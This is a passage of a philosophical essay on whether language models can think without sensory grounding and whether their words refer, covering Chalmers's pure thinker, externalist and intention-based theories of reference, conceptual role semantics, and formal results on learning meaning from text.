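In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man created all at once, fully grown and floating in space. His eyes are covered, he feels no movement of the air, and his limbs don't touch one another. Avicenna had no doubt that this man would affirm his own existence, but not the existence of his limbs or anything around him.

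On a common reading, Avicenna concluded from his example of the floating man that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta, a later medieval philosopher, used the example to argue that self-consciousness doesn't require sensory knowledge. Chalmers also uses it, but he admits that it is imperfect. The man can see, although he has nothing to look at, and he may feel his own posture or form images. At most, the example shows that a person can think without using the senses. Thought might still depend on sensory capacities that aren't in use, since the brain areas for vision might help a person think in the dark.

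Chalmers therefore replaces the man with a **pure thinker**, a being that thinks but has never had the capacity to sense and cannot form mental images. He imagines an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. For 2, 3 and 5, this gives 31. Dividing 31 by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so 31 must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. No step in this proof obviously requires senses.

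Chalmers's argument then goes as follows:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Anything conceivable at first sight is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that it is really conceivable or that its being conceivable makes it possible.
3. There is no convincing defeater here.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the unrestricted sense-thought thesis is false.

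The argument has to allow for defeaters because people can apparently conceive of impossible things. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, but someone who hasn't seen the proof may think they can conceive of one. People once conceived of water as an element, though nothing without hydrogen and oxygen in it could be water. Chalmers grants that thinking might also have a hidden essence that requires senses, and that a machine that lacked that essence would only be doing what he calls "schminking".

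He replies that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to dismiss the machine. But someone who believes models differ in kind from human thinkers could accept it, since schminking would still be a different kind of thing from thinking.

### Five theories that might rule out a pure thinker

Chalmers considers five theories that could rule out a pure thinker. Each has a weak form, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong form, which applies to all. Only the strong forms would rule one out, because a being that could think only about arithmetic would still be a pure thinker.

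| Theory | Weak form | Strong form | Chalmers's objection to the strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation is part of some concepts, such as *red* | It is part of every concept | This is much less plausible for *two*, and the evidence on mathematics points the other way |
| Externalism | Relations to the environment are part of some thoughts, such as thoughts about water | They are part of every thought | A being without senses could apparently still think that two plus two is four |
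| Extended mind | Tools in the environment are part of some thinking | They are part of all thinking | The usual argument compares tools with processes inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking needs no tools |
| Embodied mind | Bodily processes are part of some thinking | They are part of all thinking | Recent reviews find the weak form much more plausible |
| Enactive mind | Bodily action is part of some thinking | It is part of all thinking | Arithmetic may need mental actions, but probably not bodily ones |

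Externalists can also cite the philosopher Tyler Burge, who made a plausible case that even the concept *two* can depend on the environment when a person relies on other people's use of the word. Chalmers accepts this but replies that a being could have the concept without relying on anyone.

His evidence on concepts comes from *Modal and amodal cognition* (Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues, 2023). A modal representation preserves the structure of an experience, as a mental picture of a dog does, while an amodal representation is more like a description. On the traditional view, the meanings of "melody" and "stain" share a format in the mind, although people hear melodies and see stains. In some theories all concepts are modal, and in others all are amodal, but Kaup and colleagues report that most theories combine the two. *The Strong Versions of Embodied Cognition* similarly finds that strong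 embodied theories explain how people understand "pencil" but not "freedom".

This evidence concerns people, and a machine's concepts might work differently. In *Why all conscious thinking is sensory based*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people can think consciously about God or the validity of an argument only if they attach the thought to something sensory, such as an image or inner speech. But he thinks this is a result of evolution, like having four limbs. The attention system evolved to select what animals perceive, and abstract thought later had to use the same system. Carruthers notes that AI designers don't build their systems this way.

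His theory creates a problem for the claim that a pure thinker is conceivable. If he is right, nobody can imagine being one, because imagining it would involve images or inner speech. People can say only that they notice no contradiction in the description, and they can say the same about a fraction whose square is 2 until they see the proof that no such fraction exists.

### What a pure thinker could think about

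Chalmers sees no obstacle to a pure thinker having logical concepts such as *and* and *exist*, mental concepts such as *judge*, or general ones such as *part*, *cause*, *law* and *truth*. It could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also have thoughts about the outside world, such as that another thinker exists, that something causes its own thoughts, or that a certain law relates three quantities. If it can introspect, it could notice patterns in its thoughts and work out what might explain them, which would be a small empirical science.

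A thinker that had never perceived anything could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or understand how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers compares its idea of red with that of Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. The thinker could not think "this" or "that" about an object in view. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, only about whoever fits a certain description.

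Space is a harder case. Chalmers is inclined to think that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it. A pure thinker could still treat places as sets of three numbers and calculate that the distance from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 6) is √(2² + 3² + 6²) = 7.

The philosopher Catherine Wilson wrote that Descartes's immortal souls would be "numb and inert", and humans after death "almost nothing". Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but argues that it could still think a good deal. He calls it a largely structuralist thinker, meaning it could represent how things outside it are related but not what they look or feel like.

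A thinker that had never perceived anything might know very little about the world if it knew only the world's structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Someone who knows only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure knows hardly more than how many things there are, because given enough objects, one can always define relations between them that have that structure. Hypotheses about causes and laws avoid the objection, since defining a relation on paper does not make one thing cause another. How much a thinker without perception could understand about the world therefore depends heavily on whether it could have the concept of a cause without ever having acted on anything.

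### Adding language

A language model gets a great deal of text from outside, unlike a pure thinker, which gets nothing. Chalmers considers the **pure thinker/talker** a closer parallel. This being can also understand and produce language, but it receives words digitally or by a sort of telepathy, not as sounds or shapes. Chalmers again finds no reason to think such a being is impossible.

If someone sends a thinker with no senses the message "I am conscious", it can know at least that it received those words. With enough messages, it can find patterns and form theories about the world that produced them. It might learn science and history from what people tell it. It might also start to think about Obama after reading about him, as newspaper readers do, if the name stays connected to him as people pass it on. When someone says "That person is hungry", it can think about the same person by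 relying on the speaker's perception, though it would still understand red only in part.

Chalmers stipulates that the thinker/talker understands language, so the example can't show that a system could learn to understand from text alone. Bender and Koller deny that their octopus could learn what A's messages mean, and nothing here refutes them. But if a system did somehow come to understand language, its lack of eyes and ears would be no reason to say it couldn't think.

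Chalmers also asks why an image should give a model a sensory concept of red if the same image written out as text does not. The human brain processes sights and sentences quite differently, but a multimodal model receives both as numbers, and a program can write out an image file as text for a text-only model to read. Chalmers tentatively suggests that reading such a file may count as a sort of sensing. This would give text-only models a sense, though reading ordinary prose about sunsets is very different from reading an image file.

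### The reply from concept empiricism

Rice's *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* (2013) describes concept empiricism as the view that all concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of those copies. Chalmers cites the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz as strong defenders of this view. Both would dispute Chalmers's use of arithmetic and logic.

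Nobody can see or hear what "not" stands for. According to a review of Prinz's book *Furnishing the Mind*, he answers that logical words express operations on concepts rather than concepts themselves, and that mathematical thought relies on a mixture of spatial, verbal and other abilities. On this view, a pure thinker could have the operations but would have nothing to apply them to. A thinker/talker would be better off, because it would have the verbal abilities that mathematical thought uses. But Prinz's theory is about human concepts, so extending it to machines would take a further argument.

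Barsalou's view is milder than Chalmers suggests. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016), Barsalou complains that critics caricature his view, and he denies that concepts reduce to sensory and motor representations. But he doubts that the brain contains amodal symbols that work on their own. He thinks that when people think about a colour, for example, they reuse some of the systems they use to see it.

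On abstract concepts he comes close to the weak form of the theory. In one brain-imaging study he discusses, the concept *arithmetic* activated an area also active during a number task, while *convince* activated areas active during a task about mental states. He thinks people can probably use some abstract features without help from sensory areas, as they sometimes do with metaphors. Networks of associated words may also be enough for quick, rough answers, though he counts words as tied to the senses because people hear, see and speak them. *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* considers whether people carry out even symbolic operations by simulating experience, but calls the existing accounts preliminary.

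According to Chalmers, even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts. Chalmers seems to have in mind Barsalou's remark that using amodal symbols may be "a way to build a robot". The concession is grudging, since Barsalou immediately adds that roboticists have been building smarter robots for thirty years. Still, Barsalou was conjecturing about how the human brain works, and did not claim that every possible thinker must work the same way.

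Fuchs (2026), in *The experiential basis of concepts*, defends the stronger view that concepts such as space, time, causality and truth remain rooted in bodily experience and in what people do together. For example, people think of the future as in front of them and the past as behind. Words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activate different parts of the brain's motor areas, and one study found that "grasp a notion" activates the motor system as much as the literal use of the verb does. Fuchs also describes a classic experiment in which newborn kittens that could walk around learned to find their way normally, while those that rode in a small carriage later stumbled and bumped into things.

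If Fuchs is right about causality, a pure thinker could not form the hypotheses that would tell it most about the world. But his evidence does not show that every causal thought has a bodily component. Barsalou, who is sympathetic to grounding, notes that action verbs don't always activate motor areas. Fuchs also cites the origins of words, such as the German *lesen* ("to read"), which comes from a word for gathering, but Germans can read without knowing this. He concedes that bodily metaphors can't fully explain abstract concepts, so he adds social interaction to his account.

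The kittens show that movement matters to how an animal develops, but they don't show that it is part of every thought. The lack of any known human pure thinker could likewise be explained by what human development requires. Even Helen Keller could touch, smell and taste, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a person born with no senses would never learn to think. Concept empiricists would expect this, but so would anyone who believes that a human brain needs stimulation to develop properly. A neural network gets its structure from gradient descent, so its development need not have the same requirements.

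Language models also don't settle whether human thought requires having perceived anything. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that the models' fluency is no evidence against the view that human language depends on the body to some degree.

### Possible thinkers and actual models

The possibility of a thinker/talker does not show that any language model is one, as Chalmers acknowledges. He was rebutting one argument against machine thought, and he set aside others based on biology, consciousness or communicative intent.

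In his slides he goes a little further and suggests that an algorithm that truly minimized errors in predicting text would plausibly need deep models of the world and genuine thought. Enough training on that objective should therefore produce a system that thinks. He notes that one could resist this conclusion by arguing that no neural network can support thought, that an unthinking algorithm can predict text just as well, or that training cannot find the best algorithm. A sceptic who favours the unthinking algorithm needs a more practical example than Block's conversation machine.

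Chalmers listed reasons to doubt that the models of early 2023 could think, including mistakes in reasoning and a lack of stable goals, and suggested that they might be borderline cases, as fish might be. In his slides for a debate that March, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he asked whether current models understand and answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He thought that at some point it became a question about words.

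### Intelligence with grounding but without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, also hold that a machine can be intelligent without a body, but not if it is cut off from everything else. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and they think grounding does not require it. Researchers who study human concepts make a similar distinction. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* calls "embodied cognition" an ill-fitting name because factors beyond the body can also ground concepts.

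Ma and Narayanan count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone, but that the other three abilities do need grounding. To have a goal, an agent must rank some situations as better than others. To understand causes, it must act and observe what changes. To learn, it needs feedback on how well its actions worked. But an agent could meet these requirements in a digital environment.

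Their example is a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Someone tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in, and does more of what pays best. A human helps by transferring money and getting the agent past bot checks, but contributes no ideas. This human has a body, so the example shows only that the agent itself can lack one.

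Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence doesn't require a body is stronger than their argument that it requires grounding. If the four abilities together are enough for intelligence, and an agent without a body could have them all, then intelligence doesn't require a body. To prove that it requires grounding, they would have to show that nothing can be intelligent without at least one of the abilities that need grounding. They argue only that prediction alone would not satisfy any of five established definitions of intelligence. Chalmers's prover of theorems about primes would fail their test because it has no environment to act in, but he would still say that it thinks, and it would be clever by some ordinary standards.

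They concede two points to defenders of embodiment. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. They also accept that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, though they deny that intelligence requires it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists embodiment as a constraint on general intelligence, but rates it as more contested than symbol grounding or causal reasoning.

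Ma and Narayanan treat human ratings of a model's answers as a source of grounding, so an assistant could have some even if GPT-2 had none. They leave open whether text alone can ground what a model's words mean, because they think their argument works either way.

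## Can words learned only from text refer to things in the world?

A model's use of Churchill's name depends on Churchill, because people wrote about him, whereas the likeness of him that Putnam's ant traced in the sand was accidental. But this kind of dependence is not enough for reference, since smoke depends on fire without referring to it.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic that happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it, while the ants have not said anything about anyone. They ask whether a language model's sentence is more like Luke's or the ants'.

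### Names passed along a chain

On an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whoever fits the description that a speaker connects with it. Suppose Luke knows about Peano only from an article that mistakenly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke's description, "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", fits Gödel. If the older view were right, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and Luke's message would be true. But the message is false, so something other than the description must connect the name to Peano.

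The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that the connection is historical. Somebody first fixes what a name refers to, usually by giving it to a person or thing in front of them, though they can also use a description. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. Luke got "Peano" from the article, whose author got it from somebody else, and the chain leads back to Peano. Luke can refer to Peano without knowing about this chain.

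Putnam made a similar case for general words. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches is still wrong if they call an elm a beech, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that they defer to people who know the difference. He also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been referring to different liquids.

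Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, notes that some philosophers disagree and still argue that descriptions determine what a name refers to, using different descriptions. For instance, Luke might think of Peano as "the person this article calls Peano", which does fit Peano.

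Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. People used the words in a model's training text to talk about things, so the text is more than a set of shapes. If a developer trained a model on the article that Luke read, the model's "Peano" might refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does, even though neither the model nor Luke could trace the name back to Peano.

Bender and Koller hold that nobody can learn the relation between words and things from text alone. Mandelkern and Linzen avoid this part of the argument by answering that a word can stand in that relation even if its user has never learned it. So the octopus on the cable might refer to coconuts with "coconut" and still be unable to recognize one. Bender and Koller could accept this, though, since they were asking about understanding, and Putnam's cases show that reference requires little understanding.

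Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they support a generous view of who belongs with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. A screen that responds to his brainwaves shows him text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it, and writes "Get me out of here!" as well as remarks about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that most people would say Izzy had joined their community and was referring to Peano.

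That seems right, and it shows that a lack of perception doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy has a human brain, so we naturally assume that he means what he writes. Someone who doubts that a model means anything can accept all of this about Izzy and still deny that the model is like him.

### Must a speaker intend to refer?

Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain of speakers that leads back to the emperor. If a model cannot intend anything, it may not be able to join such a chain either.

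In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she sees something there and thinks it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helps settle what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

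They extend the point to words that are not ambiguous in English. Any string of marks could mean endlessly many things in different possible languages, so a speaker has to be using the conventions of one particular language. This need not involve conscious thought. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in one of them leading her to speak.

They give several reasons for thinking that a model has nothing like this:

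- The tokens it works on need not be units of meaning.
- It has the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Developers can train a network of the same design on images or proteins, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language.
- It learns to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens.

The claim about "bat" is true only where text enters the network. The network then adjusts the list to its context, so "bat" has a different list in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. If that difference affects what the model writes next, the model has something a little like Sita's two concepts.

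The other reasons are not decisive either. Letters and single speech sounds usually have no meaning, yet people build meaningful sentences from them. Nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are also much alike, yet the brain can tell sights from sounds. As for the last reason, what a network learns to do does not by itself settle what its inner states are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still claim that the two states for "bat" concern only patterns of words, but they would need evidence from inside the network.

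Koch tries to show that models can refer without intentions. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, then considers three readings of Kripke's condition. The strongest requires Luke to intend to refer to Peano in particular. A weaker one requires him to intend to refer to whoever other people call "Peano", and the weakest requires only that he not intend a new use of the name. The aardvark's owner fails the condition on all three readings, but a model with no intentions automatically meets the weakest.

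The same is true of the ants, so the weakest reading needs something more to connect a model's words with earlier uses. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch finds this connection in the way people design models. Training makes a model reproduce the patterns in human text, which keeps its use of a name in line with past use, whereas nothing keeps an ant's trail in line with anyone's use of a word. Kripke's condition was meant to ensure this consistency with past use.

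Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that reference doesn't require intention. In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), as Millière and Buckner describe it, she points to people who refer to things involuntarily and to the way children use words, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's output can still have meaning because of what its designers intended.

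Repetition alone doesn't explain which of many possible things an ambiguous word refers to. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever also defend reference without intention. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, they propose that a name used by an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information that came with the name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

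This is a good objection to a theory based only on training, but a chatbot also receives names while it is running. Koch allows that it can inherit a name's reference from a user's message. If the chatbot copied "Muhammad" from the customer's file, the chain that determines the name's reference leads to the customer. This reply is harder to make about "bat", because a conversation may contain no earlier use that settles what the word refers to.

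Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why text they consider meaningless is so useful. They say that readers pretend, often without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. Readers can learn truths this way, but the account doesn't explain why the model is reliable, since choosing a sensible interpretation doesn't make a long series of answers true under it.

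### Borrowed meaning and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their output comes from text that people wrote. Similarly, a printed biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even though the printing press has no intentions. Bibliotechnism builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library, that passes on what people already know.

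Copying is the simplest case. If a page falls out of the biography into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them. But a model also writes new sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald explain how these can refer to things by first considering simpler programs.

Suppose a program picks single words at random from a pile of books. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it does so by chance, and the sentence as a whole means nothing. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserved the structure of the original.

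A sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a meaningful sentence must also be intelligible, which in English means that someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. So both the words in a model's sentences and the intelligibility of those sentences can come from the training text.

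Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility. They imagine a language, English*, that has the same sentences as English but different meanings. A model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English. But people could understand English*, so the example doesn't show a model turning unintelligible text into intelligible text. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from the identical page of English, and the copy would have the page's English* meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so they need a different reason to deny that a model's output does, such as how much the model changes what it copies.

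New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. Starlight seems to be Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have got its reference from earlier uses.

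The name "Marion Starlight" might have got its reference from the description, since Kripke allows people to fix a name's reference that way and every word in the description was already in use. But most of the description would also fit Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died with him. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something besides the description must determine that.

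In Lederman and Mahowald's other case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. They assume, without testing it, that models can do this. The parts did not exist before the model drew the picture, so no training text could have referred to them.

They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the missing reference:

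| Whose intentions | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who rate answers in posttraining | A model without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's makers | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, but its words would not differ in meaning |
| The user who wrote the request | A program could produce the same request by chance, and the new name would still seem to refer |
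| The reader | Readers can also understand a sentence that the wind makes in sand, which means nothing |

They find the appeal to readers the most promising. The objection about chance requests is weaker than the others because it relies on the judgment that a name would refer even if nobody had meant anything by the request. A defender of borrowed meaning may not share that judgment.

The simplest explanation of the new names would be that the model intended them to stand for something. Interpretationism, a theory defended by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some chance of being true therefore has some evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that having beliefs and intentions would not make models conscious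 or especially clever, since even spiders may have beliefs. Those who reject the theory can say that the new names only appear to refer or, like Pepp, look for a more basic ability to have an object in mind.

### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question the assumption that meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is a meaningful phrase, although no such machine exists. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. People who know what a perpetual motion machine would be can connect the idea with energy, friction and fraud.

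Text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts relate to one another, so a model could learn these relations without perceiving anything. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective, and that researchers have to examine how its inner states relate to one another.

Conceptual role theory works best for words like "and". Anyone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" may conclude "it is raining and it is cold", and anyone who accepts the longer sentence may conclude either part. According to the theory, to mean *and* is to follow these rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern if its lamp lights only when two switches are on. The pattern amounts to *and* only if the parts it joins are statements, so a model would already need meaningful statements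 for its "and" to mean anything.

The problem is worse for "water". On Twin Earth the word has the same role as on Earth but refers to a different substance, so a word's role doesn't determine what it refers to. Defenders can reply that the two words share one kind of meaning and differ in another. A text-only model would then have the first kind, as a speaker does, but the word's connection to the water in rivers and taps would depend on the word's history.

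Ned Block helped develop conceptual role theories, but Millière and Buckner report that he questioned whether a concept's role is its content or only helps determine it. His version also included links from the senses and to behaviour, which a text-only model does not have in any straightforward way. Another difficulty is that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, any change of belief might change the meaning of every word. Two people who disagreed about whales could then never mean quite the same thing by "whale", or perhaps by "fish".

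Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, combines several of these ideas. He treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal forms, and credits models with a decent amount of functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. This fits the arguments about "Peano" and "and" better than a single verdict would, since a model may have learned a word's role well while being connected to what the word refers to only through other people.

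### What a learner could recover from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) used mathematics to study how much meaning a perfect learner could get from text. They started from the unit tests that Bender and Koller had accepted as a partial source of meaning, such as an assertion that 2+2 equals 4.

Let ⟦e | κ⟧ be the value of an expression *e* in a context κ, which is the text on either side of it. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the right answer:

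ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner never sees the values. It has to represent each expression so that a program can tell from the representations whether two expressions are equivalent in any given context.

Merrill and colleagues proved that this is always possible if every expression keeps the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and labels each expression with the first string that has the same value. In a small language of sums, this gives:

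| Expression | Strings tried | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2+2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 1+3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 2+3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

The first two sums get the same label, so the learner can tell that they are equivalent and that the third is not equivalent to them. It can do this without knowing that "4" has anything to do with four apples. It has recovered a pattern of sameness and difference, which is closer to a conceptual role than to reference.

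The value of many expressions depends on context. A programmer can set *x* to 2 in one program and to 7 in another, and "she" refers to different people in different stories. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some classes of languages with this feature, no learner can succeed by asking about assertions.

Their proof uses a secret number, *M*, which may be infinite. Each program contains an ordinary number *n* and an expression that is true if *n* is less than *M*. The learner has to work out when this expression is equivalent to "true". Suppose it asks about *n* = 1, 10 and 1,000, and is told each time that the two are equivalent. If *M* is infinite, they are always equivalent, but if *M* is 1,001, they stop being equivalent at *n* = 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because *M* could be finite but larger still. No finite set of questions can rule this out, so the learner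 must be wrong for some value of *M*.

The result does not mean that every language with variables is beyond such a learner. The task is impossible because the learner must give perfect answers over an unlimited range. If the learner knew *M* in advance, the task would be easy. Even without knowing *M*, a learner that only had to handle values of *n* below a million could find the cut-off with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time.

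The same difficulty arises with perception. Someone watching the programs run on a screen would also see only finitely many cases, and would not know whether *M* was infinite unless told. The theorem therefore supports the claim that finite examples can leave a rule undetermined more than the claim that perception supplies what text lacks.

In some ways the set-up makes the learner's task easier than a real model's, because the learner gets correct answers to any question, while a real model has to rely on hints from how often people write things. But the set-up also requires the learner to make no mistakes, and it lets the value of an expression depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the meaning of "that" can depend on what somebody is pointing at. Merrill and colleagues say they proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder to learn than code.

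Later experiments suggest that transparency matters in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that language models became much worse at emulating meaning in an artificial language of logic when the researchers removed only its strong transparency.

Text can also contain clues about which sentences entail others. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Ann owns a poodle" entails "Ann owns a dog". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that these relations can be worked out from a perfect model's probabilities, provided that the writers of its training text follow certain principles of good communication, such as avoiding redundancy. Writers who never said anything redundant would not add that Ann owns a dog after mentioning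 her poodle, so the omission is evidence that the first sentence entails the second.

Real writers do repeat themselves. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on actual language models and many sets of sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. They suggest that the theory doesn't account for redundancy in explanations. This is good evidence that models learn something about entailment from text, but it counts against the theory's account of how text reveals it.

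### Words that refer and speakers who think

Even if all these arguments about reference succeeded, they would not show that a model thinks. A printed biography of Churchill refers to him but has no thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Lederman and Mahowald, therefore distinguish between words that refer and a speaker who uses them to refer. Pepp draws a related distinction in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, arguing that the words people use get meaning both from what those people believe and intend and from the language itself, while a model's output gets meaning only from the language.

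If she is right, the meaning a reader finds in a model's sentence about Churchill is real, but it does not show that the model had Churchill in mind. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that a model's output means nothing, it would take a further argument to show that the model does not think, since Chalmers's pure thinker has thoughts without producing any words. Unlike a book, a model composes its sentences by calculation, and some of its intermediate states may themselves be about Churchill.

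## How much of what people know by perception can be learned from text?

A model whose states are about kettles may still lack most of what a person learns by boiling one, such as how heavy it is when full or how close a hand can safely get to the spout. But people write a good deal of this down when they complain about burns, review kettles and describe the noise. The patterns of words in a large body of text therefore partly follow what people have seen and felt, an idea the linguist J. R. Firth summed up by saying that you know a word by the company it keeps.

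Colour words show how it works. Suppose somebody counts how often three of them appear near three other words, and gets these invented figures:

| | near "sunset" | near "flame" | near "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| orange | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| blue | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Each row can be treated as an arrow in a three-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if the counts are in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap at all:

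cos(red, orange) = (8×9 + 9×7 + 1×1) / (√146 × √131) ≈ 0.98

For red and blue, the same calculation gives 0.38. By these counts, red is close to orange and far from blue, as it is in human vision, although the program that compares the counts has no information about light. A language model learns much longer lists of numbers, and does so by predicting tokens, but it relies on the same sort of evidence.

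Text gives skewed evidence about how things look, because people mostly mention what seems worth mentioning, and few bother to write that a banana was yellow. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which smaller language models gave "green" as the colour of a banana. Writers mention an object's colour more often when it is unusual, which seems to have misled the models. GPT-4 does better, giving "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls.

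### The layout of colours and directions

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied colour terms in language models, and in 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick studied how models map words onto grounded concepts. Chalmers takes this research to suggest that a model trained on text about colours or directions arranges them in nearly the same way as a multimodal model. The two arrangements are close to isomorphic, meaning that their items can be paired so that the relations between them largely match. For example, if "north" is opposite "south" and halfway between "west" and "east" in one arrangement, it is in the other too.

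A model can learn how all the compass directions relate to one another from sentences that each mention only some of them, so it learns more than which words occur together. But those relations stay the same if every direction turns by 90 degrees. A traveller who knew only the relations would still need one fixed point, such as the sunrise, to know which way to walk.

### Eighteen ratings for thousands of words

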